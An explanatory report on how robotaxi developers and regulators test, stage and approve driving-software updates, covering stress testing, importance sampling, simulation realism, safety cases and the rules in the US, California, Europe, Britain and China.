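Suppose a company the size of Waymo is 92% confident in a new release and installs it on 1% of its cars. In the first week, those cars drive 39,000 miles without a mishap, which justifies another 195,000 miles, or a week of driving by 5% of the fleet. If that week also passes without a mishap, the 234,000 total miles justify 1.17 million more, or a week of driving by 30% of the fleet. After a third week without a mishap, the whole fleet could run the new version for about 12 days before the next review.

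The horizon is shorter in calendar time when the fleet is growing. If the horizon is five times the miles already driven, a year of safe driving by a fleet of constant size covers the next five years. If the company starts with no cars and adds them at a steady rate, the first year covers only about the next 17 months.

Staging reduces the number of failures that follow a fault's first appearance, but it doesn't change how many miles it takes to find the fault. A fault that occurs once per 100,000 miles takes that many miles to appear on average, whether 40 cars drive them or 4,000. If the company then needs a week to respond, 40 cars would probably have no further failures in that time, while the full fleet would have about 39. Staging helps much less with rare faults. A fault that occurs once per 10 million miles has only about a 13% chance of appearing in the first three weeks of the example.

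The method suits slow vehicles in mines and factories better than robotaxis. Few people would be 92% confident that a robotaxi's learned software has no dangerous faults, and a single mishap reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero. Bishop and colleagues think the method could still guide the early operation of cars on public roads. They also say it applies only between upgrades, unless the company can show that no upgrade reduces safety.

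*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) defends a looser form of the same idea. It would let a company release software whose expected safety is acceptable, even though the real risk could be higher, if the company can rely on feedback from the road to reduce that uncertainty quickly. The standard is reasonable, but it depends on how quickly the company acts, and Waymo took weeks to decide on its school-bus hotfix.

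### What could justify confidence in an update

All of this depends heavily on how much doubt remains about the new version. In an example from Strigini (2025), an assessor is 90% sure that the chance of a mishap is one in 10 million, but it could otherwise be one in 100. The overall chance is then about one in 1,000. Almost all of that comes from the 10% doubt, so lowering the one-in-10-million figure tenfold would barely change the total.

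The most direct evidence for φ is the company's own history. If none of its last 50 comparable releases was worse than the one before, the clean-run rule supports a figure of about 94%. Supporting 99% would take about 300 such releases, or 25 years of monthly updates. The company would also have to know that none of them was worse, which it can rarely tell from crash counts before the next release. A figure of 99% based on road history alone is therefore hard to believe.

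Salako and colleagues describe several other kinds of evidence. The most obvious is that B is A with a known defect removed. They warn that corrections sometimes introduce new faults, so φ should reflect how often that has happened in similar projects. The new errors in Yan and colleagues' image classifiers suggest that this risk seriously limits such evidence for a retrained driving model.

The case for carrying evidence over is stronger when version B only adds a safety monitor to version A. If the monitor can only prevent failures, B fails only where A would also have failed, so B can't be worse. But a robotaxi's monitor usually has to intervene, for example by braking, and stopping suddenly on a freeway can cause a crash that A would have avoided.

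Better development methods can also justify some confidence, although a good process sometimes produces a bad release. Stress tests can help too. If a test has a higher proportion of difficult situations than the road does but is otherwise realistic, the software should fail less often on the road than in the test. This works only if the developer knows which situations are difficult for the new version.

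The number of miles B needs also depends on exactly how the assessor words a belief. In the example with 100 million miles and 95% confidence in the update, B needed another 59 million miles. If the assessor can also justify 90% confidence that B itself meets the engineering goal, the formula in Salako and colleagues reduces this to 38 million. They warn assessors not to choose whichever wording gives the best result.

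In these examples, "no worse" refers to the total rate of deaths, which can fall even if B is much more dangerous around school buses. A company would need a separate claim, with its own evidence, for each failure mode it considers unacceptable. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) similarly advises against releasing an update just because its average benchmark score has improved. It recommends targeted regression tests for minor changes and a new evaluation of the whole system when core behaviour changes.

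The company can make its argument more honest by writing down the reasons it might be wrong. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) call these "defeaters" and provide a template for using them when a system changes. For version B, one defeater might be that the tests contained no stopped buses, and another that a different module relied on the old predictions. The company would then have to answer each one with evidence or lower its confidence in the update. This makes an unsupported claim of 99% easier to challenge, although it doesn't produce a value for φ.

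## Finding failures before they happen on the road

A company that wants to rely less on an old version's record can test the new version harder before release. Such tests can have two aims, which people often confuse: finding failures so that engineers can correct them, and estimating how often the software will fail on the road.

Suppose a developer simulates 10,000 difficult scenes and the car crashes in 300. Engineers have 300 crashes to study, but the crash rate on the road isn't 3%, because the developer picked difficult scenes. If the developer had simulated 10,000 ordinary scenes without a crash, the engineers would have learned a little about the crash rate but found nothing to correct.

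*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Certification requires the third, because even the most likely failure may account for only a small part of the total risk.

### Logs, silent running, experts and test tracks

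The easiest place to look for failures is in the driving that the fleet has already done. A developer can search the logs for surprises, where another road user did something to which the software had assigned a very low probability. The developer can also look for near misses, for instance by dividing the gap to another vehicle by the closing speed. A gap of 15 metres that closes at 10 metres per second leaves 1.5 seconds before a collision.

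Near misses are useful because crashes are rare. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) puts the chance of a crash at any one moment between one in a billion and one in a million, which is hard to estimate even from a very large dataset. It proposes learning from near misses and from simulations of what might have happened. This is sensible for finding problems but riskier for estimating crash rates, because an update could change how often near misses turn into crashes.

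Log mining also finds only the events its filters are designed to detect. A car that drives confidently into an empty closed lane may cause neither a surprise nor a near miss, in which case filters for those events would not flag the error.

Developers can also run new software silently alongside the old, which they often call shadow mode. The old version drives while the new one plans its own path from the same sensor data, and the car records where they disagree. Suppose every car in the earlier hypothetical fleet, which meets 40 stopped school buses a week, silently ran a new version that would illegally pass one in four. In a week, the cars would record about ten cases in which the new version would have passed the bus while the old one stayed stopped, without putting any child at risk.

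Silent running is an open-loop test. If the new version would have braked where the car did not, the recording can't show whether the driver behind would have stopped in time. As with AutoVLA, an improvement in this test may not carry over to closed-loop driving.

Expert hazard analysis requires no driving. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists it among the basic tools of safety engineering, along with failure mode and effect analysis, in which engineers examine how each part of a system could fail and what would follow. For remote assistance, they might list "late answer", as in the San Francisco power cut, and "wrong answer", as in the Austin school-bus incident of January 2026. Such a list is easier to write in hindsight, and it doesn't show how often each failure will happen.

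On a closed course, a developer can test a real car with its sensors and brakes, using dummies in place of pedestrians, but can do only a limited number of runs. By the clean-run rule, 300 runs without a failure show, at 95% confidence, only that the car fails in fewer than 1% of such runs. Test tracks are therefore better for checking how the car handles a particular danger, or whether the simulator is accurate, than for estimating the rate of rare failures.

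### Searching for the most likely failure

Simulation allows far more test runs than driving on the road, and a computer can choose which ones to run. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes a method of searching for the most likely sequence of events that leads to a failure. Researchers first used the method on an aircraft collision avoidance system. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) adapts it to a car with noisy sensors approaching a pedestrian crossing.

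The search needs a simulator, a definition of failure, and a model of how likely each disturbance is. A disturbance might be a pedestrian speeding up or an error in a sensor reading. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the problem as:

maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, s_t, a_t), subject to s_t being in E

Here, s is the state of the simulated world at each step, a is the disturbance, and E is the set of failures, such as collisions. The search looks for the most probable sequence that ends in a failure.

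One way to find the most likely failure is to use reinforcement learning to train an adversary that controls the disturbances but doesn't change the driving software. At each step, the adversary's reward is the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose. If time runs out without a failure, it receives a large penalty. Adding the logarithms of the probabilities gives the logarithm of their product, so the most likely path to a failure has the highest total reward, provided that the penalty is large enough.

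Suppose the car hits the pedestrian if the pedestrian suddenly sprints, a one-in-a-billion event. It also hits the pedestrian after six small disturbances in a row, each with a one-in-ten chance. The six disturbances together have a one-in-a-million chance, so the search should prefer that path, though a person writing test cases might well think of the sprint first.

Adaptive stress testing tends to find unhelpful failures. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) report in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that it often finds crashes no driver could have avoided and keeps rediscovering the same types. When they added knowledge about driving to the search, it found a larger and more varied set of failures. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023) similarly notes that methods that look for any failure tend to settle on a single failure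 mode.

Differential adaptive stress testing may be the most relevant version of this method for software that a company keeps correcting. It looks for failures that occur in one system but not another, so a developer could run it on the old and new releases to search for regressions. But the 2018 demonstration was on aircraft systems, and driving scenes have many more things that can vary.

### Estimating how often a failure happens

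The simplest estimate comes from drawing scenes at random, as often as they occur on the road, and dividing the number of failures by the number of runs. If the true failure probability is P and the developer makes n runs, the standard error relative to P is about 1/√(nP). Setting this to 10% gives:

n = 100/P

If a failure occurs once in a million runs, 100 million runs would produce about 100 failures, give or take ten. At one second per run, one computer would need more than three years to complete them.

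Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by drawing difficult scenes more often than they occur and correcting for it afterwards. Let p(x) be the probability of scene x on the road and q(x) its probability in the test. The estimate is the average, over scenes drawn from q, of:

failure(x) × p(x)/q(x)

Failure(x) is 1 if the car fails and 0 if it doesn't. If a scene appears in the test 1,000 times as often as it occurs on the road, a failure in it counts as a thousandth of a failure. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* explains to engineers that a developer who oversamples risky scenes can't report the raw share of failures as the real rate.

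Suppose one scene in 100,000 contains a closed lane with a missing sign, and the car fails in a tenth of those scenes. The failure probability is then one in a million. If the developer makes half of the test scenes closures of this kind, each closure gets a weight of 0.00001/0.5, or 0.00002. The car fails in 5% of the test runs, and 5% times 0.00002 again gives one in a million. Estimating this probability with a relative error of 10% now takes about 1,900 runs, or about half an hour at one second per run.

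This works so well only because the developer already knew where the failures were. Suppose the car also fails in one ordinary scene in a million, which doubles the true rate. About 950 of the 1,900 runs would be ordinary scenes, so the developer would probably never see that failure and would report half the true rate with a misleadingly small margin of error. About one test campaign in 1,000 would catch the failure, but it would have a weight of about 2, making the estimate about 500 times too high.

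Choosing q is therefore the hard part. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) points out that dangerous events are rare and that each driving scene involves a very large number of variables. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) tries to learn a good q, choosing each disturbance according to the system's current state. This helps with failures that develop over many steps, but the method still has to find the failures.

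In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimated the probabilities of events as rare as one in a billion in generative models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. They altered a model's weights to make the rare event more common, then corrected the estimate for the change. They checked the method against independent probability estimates for more than 300 events. The study covers the random outputs of generative models, not cars, but traffic simulators increasingly use such models, so a similar method might work there.

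### Training simulated traffic to be dangerous

A 2023 study in *Nature* by Feng and colleagues applied these ideas to whole streams of traffic. According to Mcity, the University of Michigan's test centre for automated vehicles, the method removes the long stretches in which everyone behaves as expected and trains neural networks on the dangerous moments. The simulated drivers then create dangerous situations more often than real drivers would, and the method corrects its estimate for the difference.

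The researchers drove a real car on highway and urban test tracks, and used augmented reality to surround it with simulated vehicles. They claimed that the method evaluates a car 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. At that speed-up, 1,000 to 100,000 runs would replace 100 million. The speed-up doesn't correct errors in the traffic model, which would still make the results wrong.

*TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, presents an open-source simulator in which drivers cut in, cyclists swerve and pedestrians run into the road, each with a set probability. The team tested the planning part of Autoware, an open-source driving system, in about 6,000 episodes that took 936 hours of computing. They estimated 0.00416 crashes per mile, or one every 240 miles, about 2,000 times the rate they give for human drivers.

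Autoware received the true positions of surrounding objects and states of the traffic lights, so the estimate includes no perception errors. It also depends on how the simulated drivers behave. For both reasons, it is not a measure of Autoware's crash rate on real streets.

In a demonstration with a fuller simulation, another vehicle cut in front of the Autoware car, which braked to a stop. After the other vehicle drove off, the car accelerated so cautiously that the driver behind ran into it. A test that ended once the car had avoided the first vehicle would have missed this failure.

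### Generating unusual scenes

Someone has to build the objects and roads in a conventional simulator, whereas generative world models learn from video and produce new scenes that respond to what the car does. Waymo (2026) adapted one from Google DeepMind's Genie 3 and introduced it in February. It produces camera images and matching lidar data, and engineers can change the weather, the road layout or the other road users, partly by typing a description. It can also turn ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would have recorded.

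Waymo's examples of scenes its simulator can generate include a tornado, an elephant, a pedestrian dressed as a T-rex and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. The San Antonio flood incident came two months after the announcement. Being able to generate a flood evidently didn't ensure that Waymo had tested the right combination of water and speed, or fixed any failure that test found. The announcement also doesn't report how many failures the simulator found, so it isn't evidence of how well the simulator finds faults.

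Other companies have built similar tools. In *NVIDIA OmniDreams*, Basant, Kar and colleagues (2026) connected a real-time world model to a driving model and a simulator. They say it can address rare cases that standard simulators struggle to recreate. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) can generate 45 seconds of seven-camera video, and Xiaomi uses the generated scenes for closed-loop tests of its driving software. The Xiaomi team used a public benchmark to measure how closely the statistics of generated images and video match those of real ones.

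Realistic images are weak evidence that a simulated test is good. Making the images more realistic may not change how the car drives, but a small timing error can determine whether it brakes in time. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) warns that a generator steered toward dangerous scenes may produce ones that score as dangerous but are physically or behaviourally implausible. The survey adds that the field still lacks standard ways to measure how well generated scenes cover rare situations, how plausible they are and whether they make driving safer.

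*OpenLongTail* (2026) takes video from a front camera, generates the missing side and rear views, and uses the result to train driving models. The trained models did better in closed-loop simulation of 53 rare events. This supports using generated data for training, but it doesn't show how many failures the tool would find in a mature system.

### Language models that propose scenes

Language models can help decide which scenes to build. In *AnchorDrive* (2026), a language model outlines how a dangerous encounter unfolds, and a diffusion model, the type of model behind many image generators, turns the outline into more realistic paths. *VILTA* (2026) uses a vision-language model as the adversary during training, so the scenes can change as the driving model improves. *VILTA* reports that the resulting driving is safer and more robust, especially in rare events.

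Crash reports are another source of test scenes. *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) uses a language model to turn police narratives and sketches into scenes that run in the CARLA simulator. In one report, a driver fell asleep and drifted across the centre line into the path of an oncoming Volkswagen. Two independent assessors rated how well each simulated scene matched its report, on a four-point scale from "match" to "no match". The scenes are based on real crashes, but only ones that human drivers had, so they omit problems specific to robotaxis, such as a car waiting in the road for a remote assistant.

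A language model could also triage the results, for example by grouping thousands of simulated crashes by apparent cause and discarding unrealistic ones before an engineer looks at them. That would save a lot of time, but the developer would have to check a sample of the discarded crashes as well as the selected ones, because a model that wrongly labels one kind of crash as unrealistic will probably do so every time.

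### Do simulated failures happen in real cars?

A simulator can give false confidence by missing failures that happen in reality, or raise false alarms by producing failures that don't. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) found both problems with a small model car on an indoor track.

The researchers compared a modular driving system that used depth sensing with an end-to-end system that used a camera. Each drove in the real room and in an ordinary simulation. In "vehicle-in-the-loop" tests, the real car moved but received simulated sensor data. In mixed-reality tests, the researchers inserted simulated objects into the real sensor data. The table shows how many runs ended in a collision or off the road.

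| System and track | Real | Simulation | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular, harder track | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end, harder track | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |

When given the true positions of the obstacles, the modular system completed all eight runs in both reality and simulation. Its failures therefore came from perception, which the ordinary simulation had made too easy. The samples are small, and a difference as large as four failures in eight runs against none in eight would arise by chance about 8% of the time. The end-to-end results are more convincing, because the simulation was wrong in every run on both tracks. All of these tests used a toy-sized car in a laboratory, so the results may not apply to robotaxis.

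Mixed reality matched the real results best, but it needs a real car for every run. A developer could use it to check the most worrying failures found by a larger search in simulation.

*AETHER* (2026) tested four planners in reconstructions of recorded streets and found that the traffic alone can cause many false alarms. When the other vehicles replayed their recorded movements, 39% to 47% of episodes ended in a collision, depending on the planner. Most of these collisions were not the planner's fault, and in almost all of those, a replayed vehicle rear-ended the planner's car, which had left its recorded path.

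The researchers then let the other vehicles react to the planner instead of replaying their recorded movements. In 656 matched episodes, collisions that were not the planner's fault fell from 195 to 9. Collisions that were its fault rose from 113 to 139, a difference that could be due to chance. Engineers relying on replay would therefore have investigated many failures that the simulator caused. But reactive traffic also relies on assumptions, and the researchers haven't tested whether it matches real driving.

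Comparing simulation with full-size cars is harder when the manoeuvre is dangerous. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) studied J-turns, in which a car reversing at speed spins round to face forward. It used simulation to choose the safest conditions for the real trials, which were run at about 6 metres per second. Comparing the simulated and real results exposed a defect that neither had revealed alone. Luo and colleagues' track test was another comparison with a full-size car.

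*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl et al., 2026) reviews 235 studies that measure or try to reduce the gap between simulation and reality. Only 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions, and eight reported pass/fail or disengagement rates. Many more compared sensor data or vehicle paths. The review calls for matched real and simulated runs that report differences in both outcomes and these other measurements, including cases where the car only just passes or fails.

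### How many different failures?

A search that reports 1,000 crashes may have found 1,000 different problems or the same one repeatedly. Published studies seem to count failed runs more often than distinct failures. *TeraSim* gives a crash rate and describes one sequence in detail, but doesn't count the distinct kinds of failure. *AETHER* usefully separates collisions by fault, but two collisions that are both the planner's fault may have nothing else in common.

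The model-car study compared the type and place of each failure. The modular system's four real failures on the harder track were two collisions and two departures from the track. Mixed-reality tests also produced two of each, with the collisions in the same place as the real ones. Vehicle-in-the-loop tests produced one collision, with a different obstacle, and one departure, in a different area. Counting failures alone would suggest that the vehicle-in-the-loop tests found half of the real failures, but they may have found different ones.

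In practice, a failure mode is whatever one correction removes, so the best way to test whether failures are distinct is probably to correct one and rerun the others. This takes a lot of work, but it measures what the developer needs to know. Grouping crashes by the similarity of their paths takes less work, but the number of groups then depends on how similar two paths must be to be grouped together.

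A developer could apply the Good-Turing estimate to the kinds of failure that a search found only once, but the result would be the chance that the next search run reveals a new kind. That chance may differ on the road, because cars there meet scenes in different proportions than the search does.

### What a simulator can't represent

The main objection to these methods is that a search can find only failures that its simulator can represent. If the simulator doesn't model glare, no search will find cases where the camera misses a pedestrian because the sun is low. If a fifth of the real failure probability comes from things missing from the simulator, an otherwise perfect estimate will be 20% too low, however many runs it uses.

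World models greatly expand the set of possible test scenes because they can produce glare, elephants and much else that nobody built by hand. But they are less predictable than a hand-built simulator, so a developer has to check that light, sensors and people in the generated scene behave as they should. A person or a search program also still has to specify the right scene.

Another reply is that finding many real failures doesn't require an exotic simulator. The two recalls Rivers describes concerned closed lanes and police hand signals. DoNews' *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (2026) makes this point about Waymo's earlier recalls over floodwater and construction zones, which it calls familiar scenes recombined with speed, traffic and temporary signs. It concludes that no model can list every situation in advance, and that developers should concentrate on turning each failure into new training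 and test material. It is right that the elements are familiar, but this is also a reason for optimism about search, because computers are good at recombining familiar elements.

Researchers can also check whether simulated traffic produces crashes at a realistic rate and of realistic kinds. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* trained a traffic model on one roundabout and compared it with police crash reports from 2016 to 2020. The model produced 1.25 crashes per 10,000 kilometres, against 1.21 in reality, and the mix of crash types and severities was also close. This is impressive for one roundabout, but it doesn't show that the model would be right about a different junction or about how people behave around a car with nobody in it.

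Simulated crashes can be too aggressive. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) points out that real drivers usually notice the danger and try to brake or swerve, while simulated drivers often collide without reacting. A car that learns to avoid drivers who don't react may not have learned to deal with one who brakes late. The paper's method retrieves similar real crashes to guide the simulated drivers.

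None of these replies covers failures that arise outside the simulated scene. A simulator of one car on one street can't represent a queue of requests for remote help, however realistic its images are. The developer needs a separate model of the fleet, the staff and the phone network, and needs hazard analysis to identify that such a model is necessary.

Simulator errors are a much bigger problem for estimating reliability than for finding failures. A poor simulator can still reveal a real fault, which engineers can confirm on a track, but a reliability estimate from it may be wrong by an unknown amount. Ten thousand passes aren't independent evidence if the scenes share the simulator's errors, because the same mistake may affect every result.

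### When has a developer tested enough scenarios?

Developers often measure progress by coverage, the share of planned scenarios they have tested. They might start with a general scenario, such as a car cutting in, then list its variables and choose values for each. Ten variables with five values each give almost 9.8 million combinations.

Coverage also depends on arbitrary choices about which values to test. If a developer tests gaps of 1 second and 2 seconds, it can report full coverage and miss a failure at 1.4 seconds. Adding values in between lowers the coverage figure without changing the car. Zhao and colleagues argue in their 2025 paper on scenario-based testing that even 100% coverage by some criterion leaves the remaining risk unknown, so a developer can't use coverage to decide when to stop testing.

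One proposed measure is the probability of failure in a scenario drawn at random from real driving. As with a fleet's crash rate, each kind of scenario counts in proportion to its share of driving. The developer can test rare kinds as often as it likes, as long as it knows how common they are. But those shares change with new roads, roadworks and cities, and a developer may not know them well for the rarest scenarios.

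The same paper disputes that testing chosen scenarios always improves safety more than random driving. Suppose a developer can run 10,000 tests. It can draw them at random from ordinary driving or divide them equally among 100 kinds of scenario. The software has one fault, which affects only one of these kinds. The table gives the chance of finding the fault under the paper's model, using illustrative numbers.

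| Where the fault is | Random tests | 100 tests of each kind |
|---|---|---|
| A kind that makes up 0.1% of driving; the car fails in 2% of these scenes | 18% | 87% |
| A kind that makes up 10% of driving; the car fails in 0.2% of these scenes | 86% | 18% |

Equal testing is much better at finding the rare fault but much worse at finding the common one, which is more serious to miss because it causes ten times as many failures on the road. A sensible developer would use both testing methods, and run more tests on the kinds of scenario where a failure would be severe.

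Zhao and colleagues also suggest a way to test the simulator. In their example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 real scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). They require 95% confidence that the two rates differ by less than two percentage points. The confidence is only 83%, so the simulator fails. After engineers improve it, 2,000 new runs produce 58 near misses (2.9%), and it just passes.

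The developer then makes 50,000 runs with the improved simulator and gets a rate of 2.83%, with a 95% interval from about 2.7% to 3.0%. This interval applies only to the simulator. Given the two-point tolerance, the real rate could be from about 0.8% to 4.8%, and more runs would not narrow that range.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge these limits and present the method as a proof of concept. It works best for near misses, which are common enough to compare. Failures as rare as fatal crashes would almost certainly not appear in 500 real scenarios, so a simulator that could never produce them would pass.

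## Who must test what, before and after release

A developer can test a correction in many ways before release, but the law requires few of them. We can compare legal regimes by whether their rules would reveal a correction that stopped only the reported failures. To reveal one, somebody must test the correction on new variants of those failures before release, or count failures of the same kind afterwards and act if they continue.

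### Self-certification in the United States

US manufacturers certify that their own models meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and the regulator may check the certification later. The standards cover features such as brakes, lights and crash protection, but none includes a test of how well an automated system drives.

NHTSA opened its audit of Tesla's Cybercab the day commercial service began. It will examine, among other things, how much Tesla relied on its own decision that some standards don't apply to the car. The audit is about certification, so it may reveal little about how well the software drives.

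Companies can also publish safety self-assessments, which NHTSA has encouraged for nearly a decade. *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (the law firm Covington, 2026) notes that these are voluntary, that NHTSA doesn't approve or comment on them, and that most are high-level narratives.

A software update doesn't by itself trigger any federal requirement. If it corrects a safety defect, the company must file a recall report, but it doesn't have to show test results. If the fix worked only for the specific cases it was meant to correct, federal regulators would find out only after cars had failed again and somebody had noticed.

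This may change. A bill in Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, would set federal safety standards for automated vehicles and strengthen NHTSA's authority, according to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*. NHTSA (2026), requesting comments on a draft global rule, also asked how that rule could relate to future U.S. action.

### State permits in California

California also requires a permit. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted stricter rules on April 28, 2026, summarised in the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply for commercial service. Ordinary cars need 50,000 test miles at each stage.

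Driving 50,000 miles without a failure provides very little evidence of reliability. By the clean-run rule, it shows at 95% confidence only that failures are rarer than one per 16,700 miles. Waymo's fleet drives that far in about two hours.

The company must also describe its safety case, the structured argument that its system is safe, and the department may consult outside experts about it. The department must then be satisfied that the system poses no "unreasonable risk". Covington notes that the rules don't define this term.

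The rules treat later changes oddly. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* lists seven changes that require an amended permit:

- a different level of automation
- a new type of road
- a top speed more than 15 miles per hour higher
- a new geographic area
- the removal of a restricted condition, such as a type of weather
- a new vehicle make or model
- different days or hours of operation

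The operator of an ordinary car must update its safety case, drive 25,000 test miles and wait for approval for any of these changes, which don't include software corrections. A company could retrain its entire driving model without a new application, but it would need one to extend its permitted operating hours from midnight to 1 a.m.

California requires the company to certify that it will update the software as necessary to improve safety, but does not check those updates in advance. Afterwards, the department can demand details of every incident of a given type, including the software version. These details could reveal that a fix covered only the original case, but not until the failure has happened again.

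### Approval before sale in Europe

In Europe, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. For automated driving, the European Union requires physical tests and documents in which the manufacturer demonstrates that the system is free of unreasonable risk throughout its life. The manufacturer also needs a safety management system, which is a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks.

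The EU has allowed driverless vehicles for certain uses since 2022 through a small-series scheme, according to the draft amendment quoted in Europalov's *Sikkerhetsforordningen for motorvogner 2019* (2026). The final amendment was the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026). It took effect on March 24, 2026 and allowed large-scale production of cars with automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026). Robotaxis appear to remain under the small-series limits.

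A UN forum approved the first global rules for automated driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes two versions of the rules, a UN regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale and a global technical regulation that each country, including the United States, would have to put into its own law.

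The UN regulation, provisionally number 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries on July 30, 2026, and the text counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of those countries object. The regulation therefore cannot take effect before the end of January 2027.

Both versions rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on tests with pass marks, according to the minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the same choice. The choice seems sensible, because developers would soon tune their software to a fixed test. But whether an audit exposes a case fix then depends on what the auditor examines. An auditor would probably expose one by testing the software on new lane closures, but not by only confirming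 that the company has a procedure for testing corrections.

An older UN regulation, number 156, governs software updates. The manufacturer must judge whether each update affects anything the authority approved and, if so, get the approval extended before installing it. The authority may therefore never see a correction that the manufacturer considers minor. The UN group behind the new rules lists system updates among its future tasks and wants three more years for this work, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

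### Britain and China

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to drive at least as safely as careful and competent human drivers. This is a stricter standard than average human driving. A company must keep its vehicles up to the required standard after authorisation, and the government can suspend or withdraw the authorisation if it doesn't.

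The Act also creates inspectors who investigate incidents to find their causes, not to assign blame. They could be good at recognising a case fix, because that requires knowing whether a new failure has the same cause as an old one. But the Act leaves most details, including the treatment of updates, to later regulations. The government planned to have the full system running in the second half of 2027, and to permit pilot passenger services before then.

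On paper, China has the strictest rule on updates. A 2021 industry ministry policy bars manufacturers from adding or updating automated driving functions over the air without approval. A 2025 notice from the ministry and the market regulator tightened supervision of both updates and recalls. These rules mainly cover production cars. Robotaxi companies have typically worked under city permits for testing and demonstration, which require tests on a closed site first.

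China's delegate told the UN forum that the country was preparing a national rule based on the global draft, with additional and more detailed provisions. Prior approval lets a regulator test each correction on new variants, but it mostly adds delay if the regulator only reviews the company's own results.

| Regime | Who checks before release | What a software fix triggers | Would it catch a case fix? |
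|---|---|---|---|
| US federal rules | The company | A recall report, if the fix corrects a safety defect | Only after failures recur |
| California | The state, for the permit | No new permit, unless the service also changes | Only after failures recur, or if the state requests tests |
| EU and UN approval | An approval authority | An extension, if the fix affects approved features | Perhaps, if the authority uses its own variants |
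| Britain | The government, once the full system starts | Depends on later regulations | Perhaps, through incident investigations |
| China | The ministry for production cars, cities for most robotaxis | Ministry approval, for automated functions in production cars | Perhaps, if approval includes new tests |

None of these regimes clearly requires somebody outside the company to test each correction on variants the company hasn't seen.

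### The safety case and UL 4600

A safety case consists of claims, the arguments for them, and evidence. One claim might be that the cars stay out of closed freeway lanes. The argument could be that the company knows about most closures in advance and that the cars detect the rest in time. The evidence would include map records, simulations and road tests.

This structure helps with corrections because it shows what a fix depends on. If all the simulated closures came from recorded incidents, a reviewer can point out that the evidence supports a case fix but not the broader claim.

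The best-known standard for such arguments is UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products that Koopman helped write, first published in 2020. It specifies what a safety case must address and requires an independent assessment, but it doesn't set a pass mark for driving or prescribe particular road tests.

Its most useful feature here is probably the safety performance indicator, a measurement tied to a particular claim. For example, the company might count how many times its cars enter closed lanes per 1,000 closures and set a limit. If the cars exceed the limit, the claim is false or at least doubtful, even if the overall crash rate is excellent. The company must then revisit its argument as well as its software after every recurrence.

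California defines the safety case broadly. Covington counts 14 safety areas that it must address, and says some companies objected that this goes beyond the definition in UL 4600. The DMV rejected the objection. But the state requires only a description of the safety case and its evidence, so a reviewer could read a sound summary without learning that all the tests used familiar scenes.

### How Waymo approves a release

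Whatever the regime, the company usually makes the most important decision, which is whether to approve a release. Waymo's *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025) provides guidelines for this decision. It treats approval as an assessment of the risk that remains in a proposed release, proposes criteria for that assessment, and describes how an organisation should decide. The criteria are general so that companies with different technology can use them.

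The guidelines make it harder for a company to justify a release with one favourable number. They are less useful to an outsider who wants to know whether a particular fix works, because the paper explains how to make the judgement but doesn't report Waymo's results for each release.

After publishing the guidelines in May 2025, Waymo approved both the release that introduced its school-bus fault and the hotfix that didn't end the violations. Even a careful process can still miss things, and we don't know how many bad releases this process stopped. But these two approvals are a good reason for someone else to check corrections to serious faults.

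### The recall query as a test of a remedy

A recall query is the closest US law comes to testing a fix. A manufacturer has to remedy a safety defect, and an update that leaves the defect in place doesn't end that duty. If NHTSA decides the remedy is inadequate, it can order the company to do more, though companies often agree to another recall first.

The main precedent began in December 2023, when Tesla recalled about two million cars because Autopilot, its driver assistance system, did too little to keep drivers attentive. The remedy was a software update with more alerts and controls. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a recall query, citing its own preliminary tests and crashes in updated cars. It soon listed 20 such crashes.

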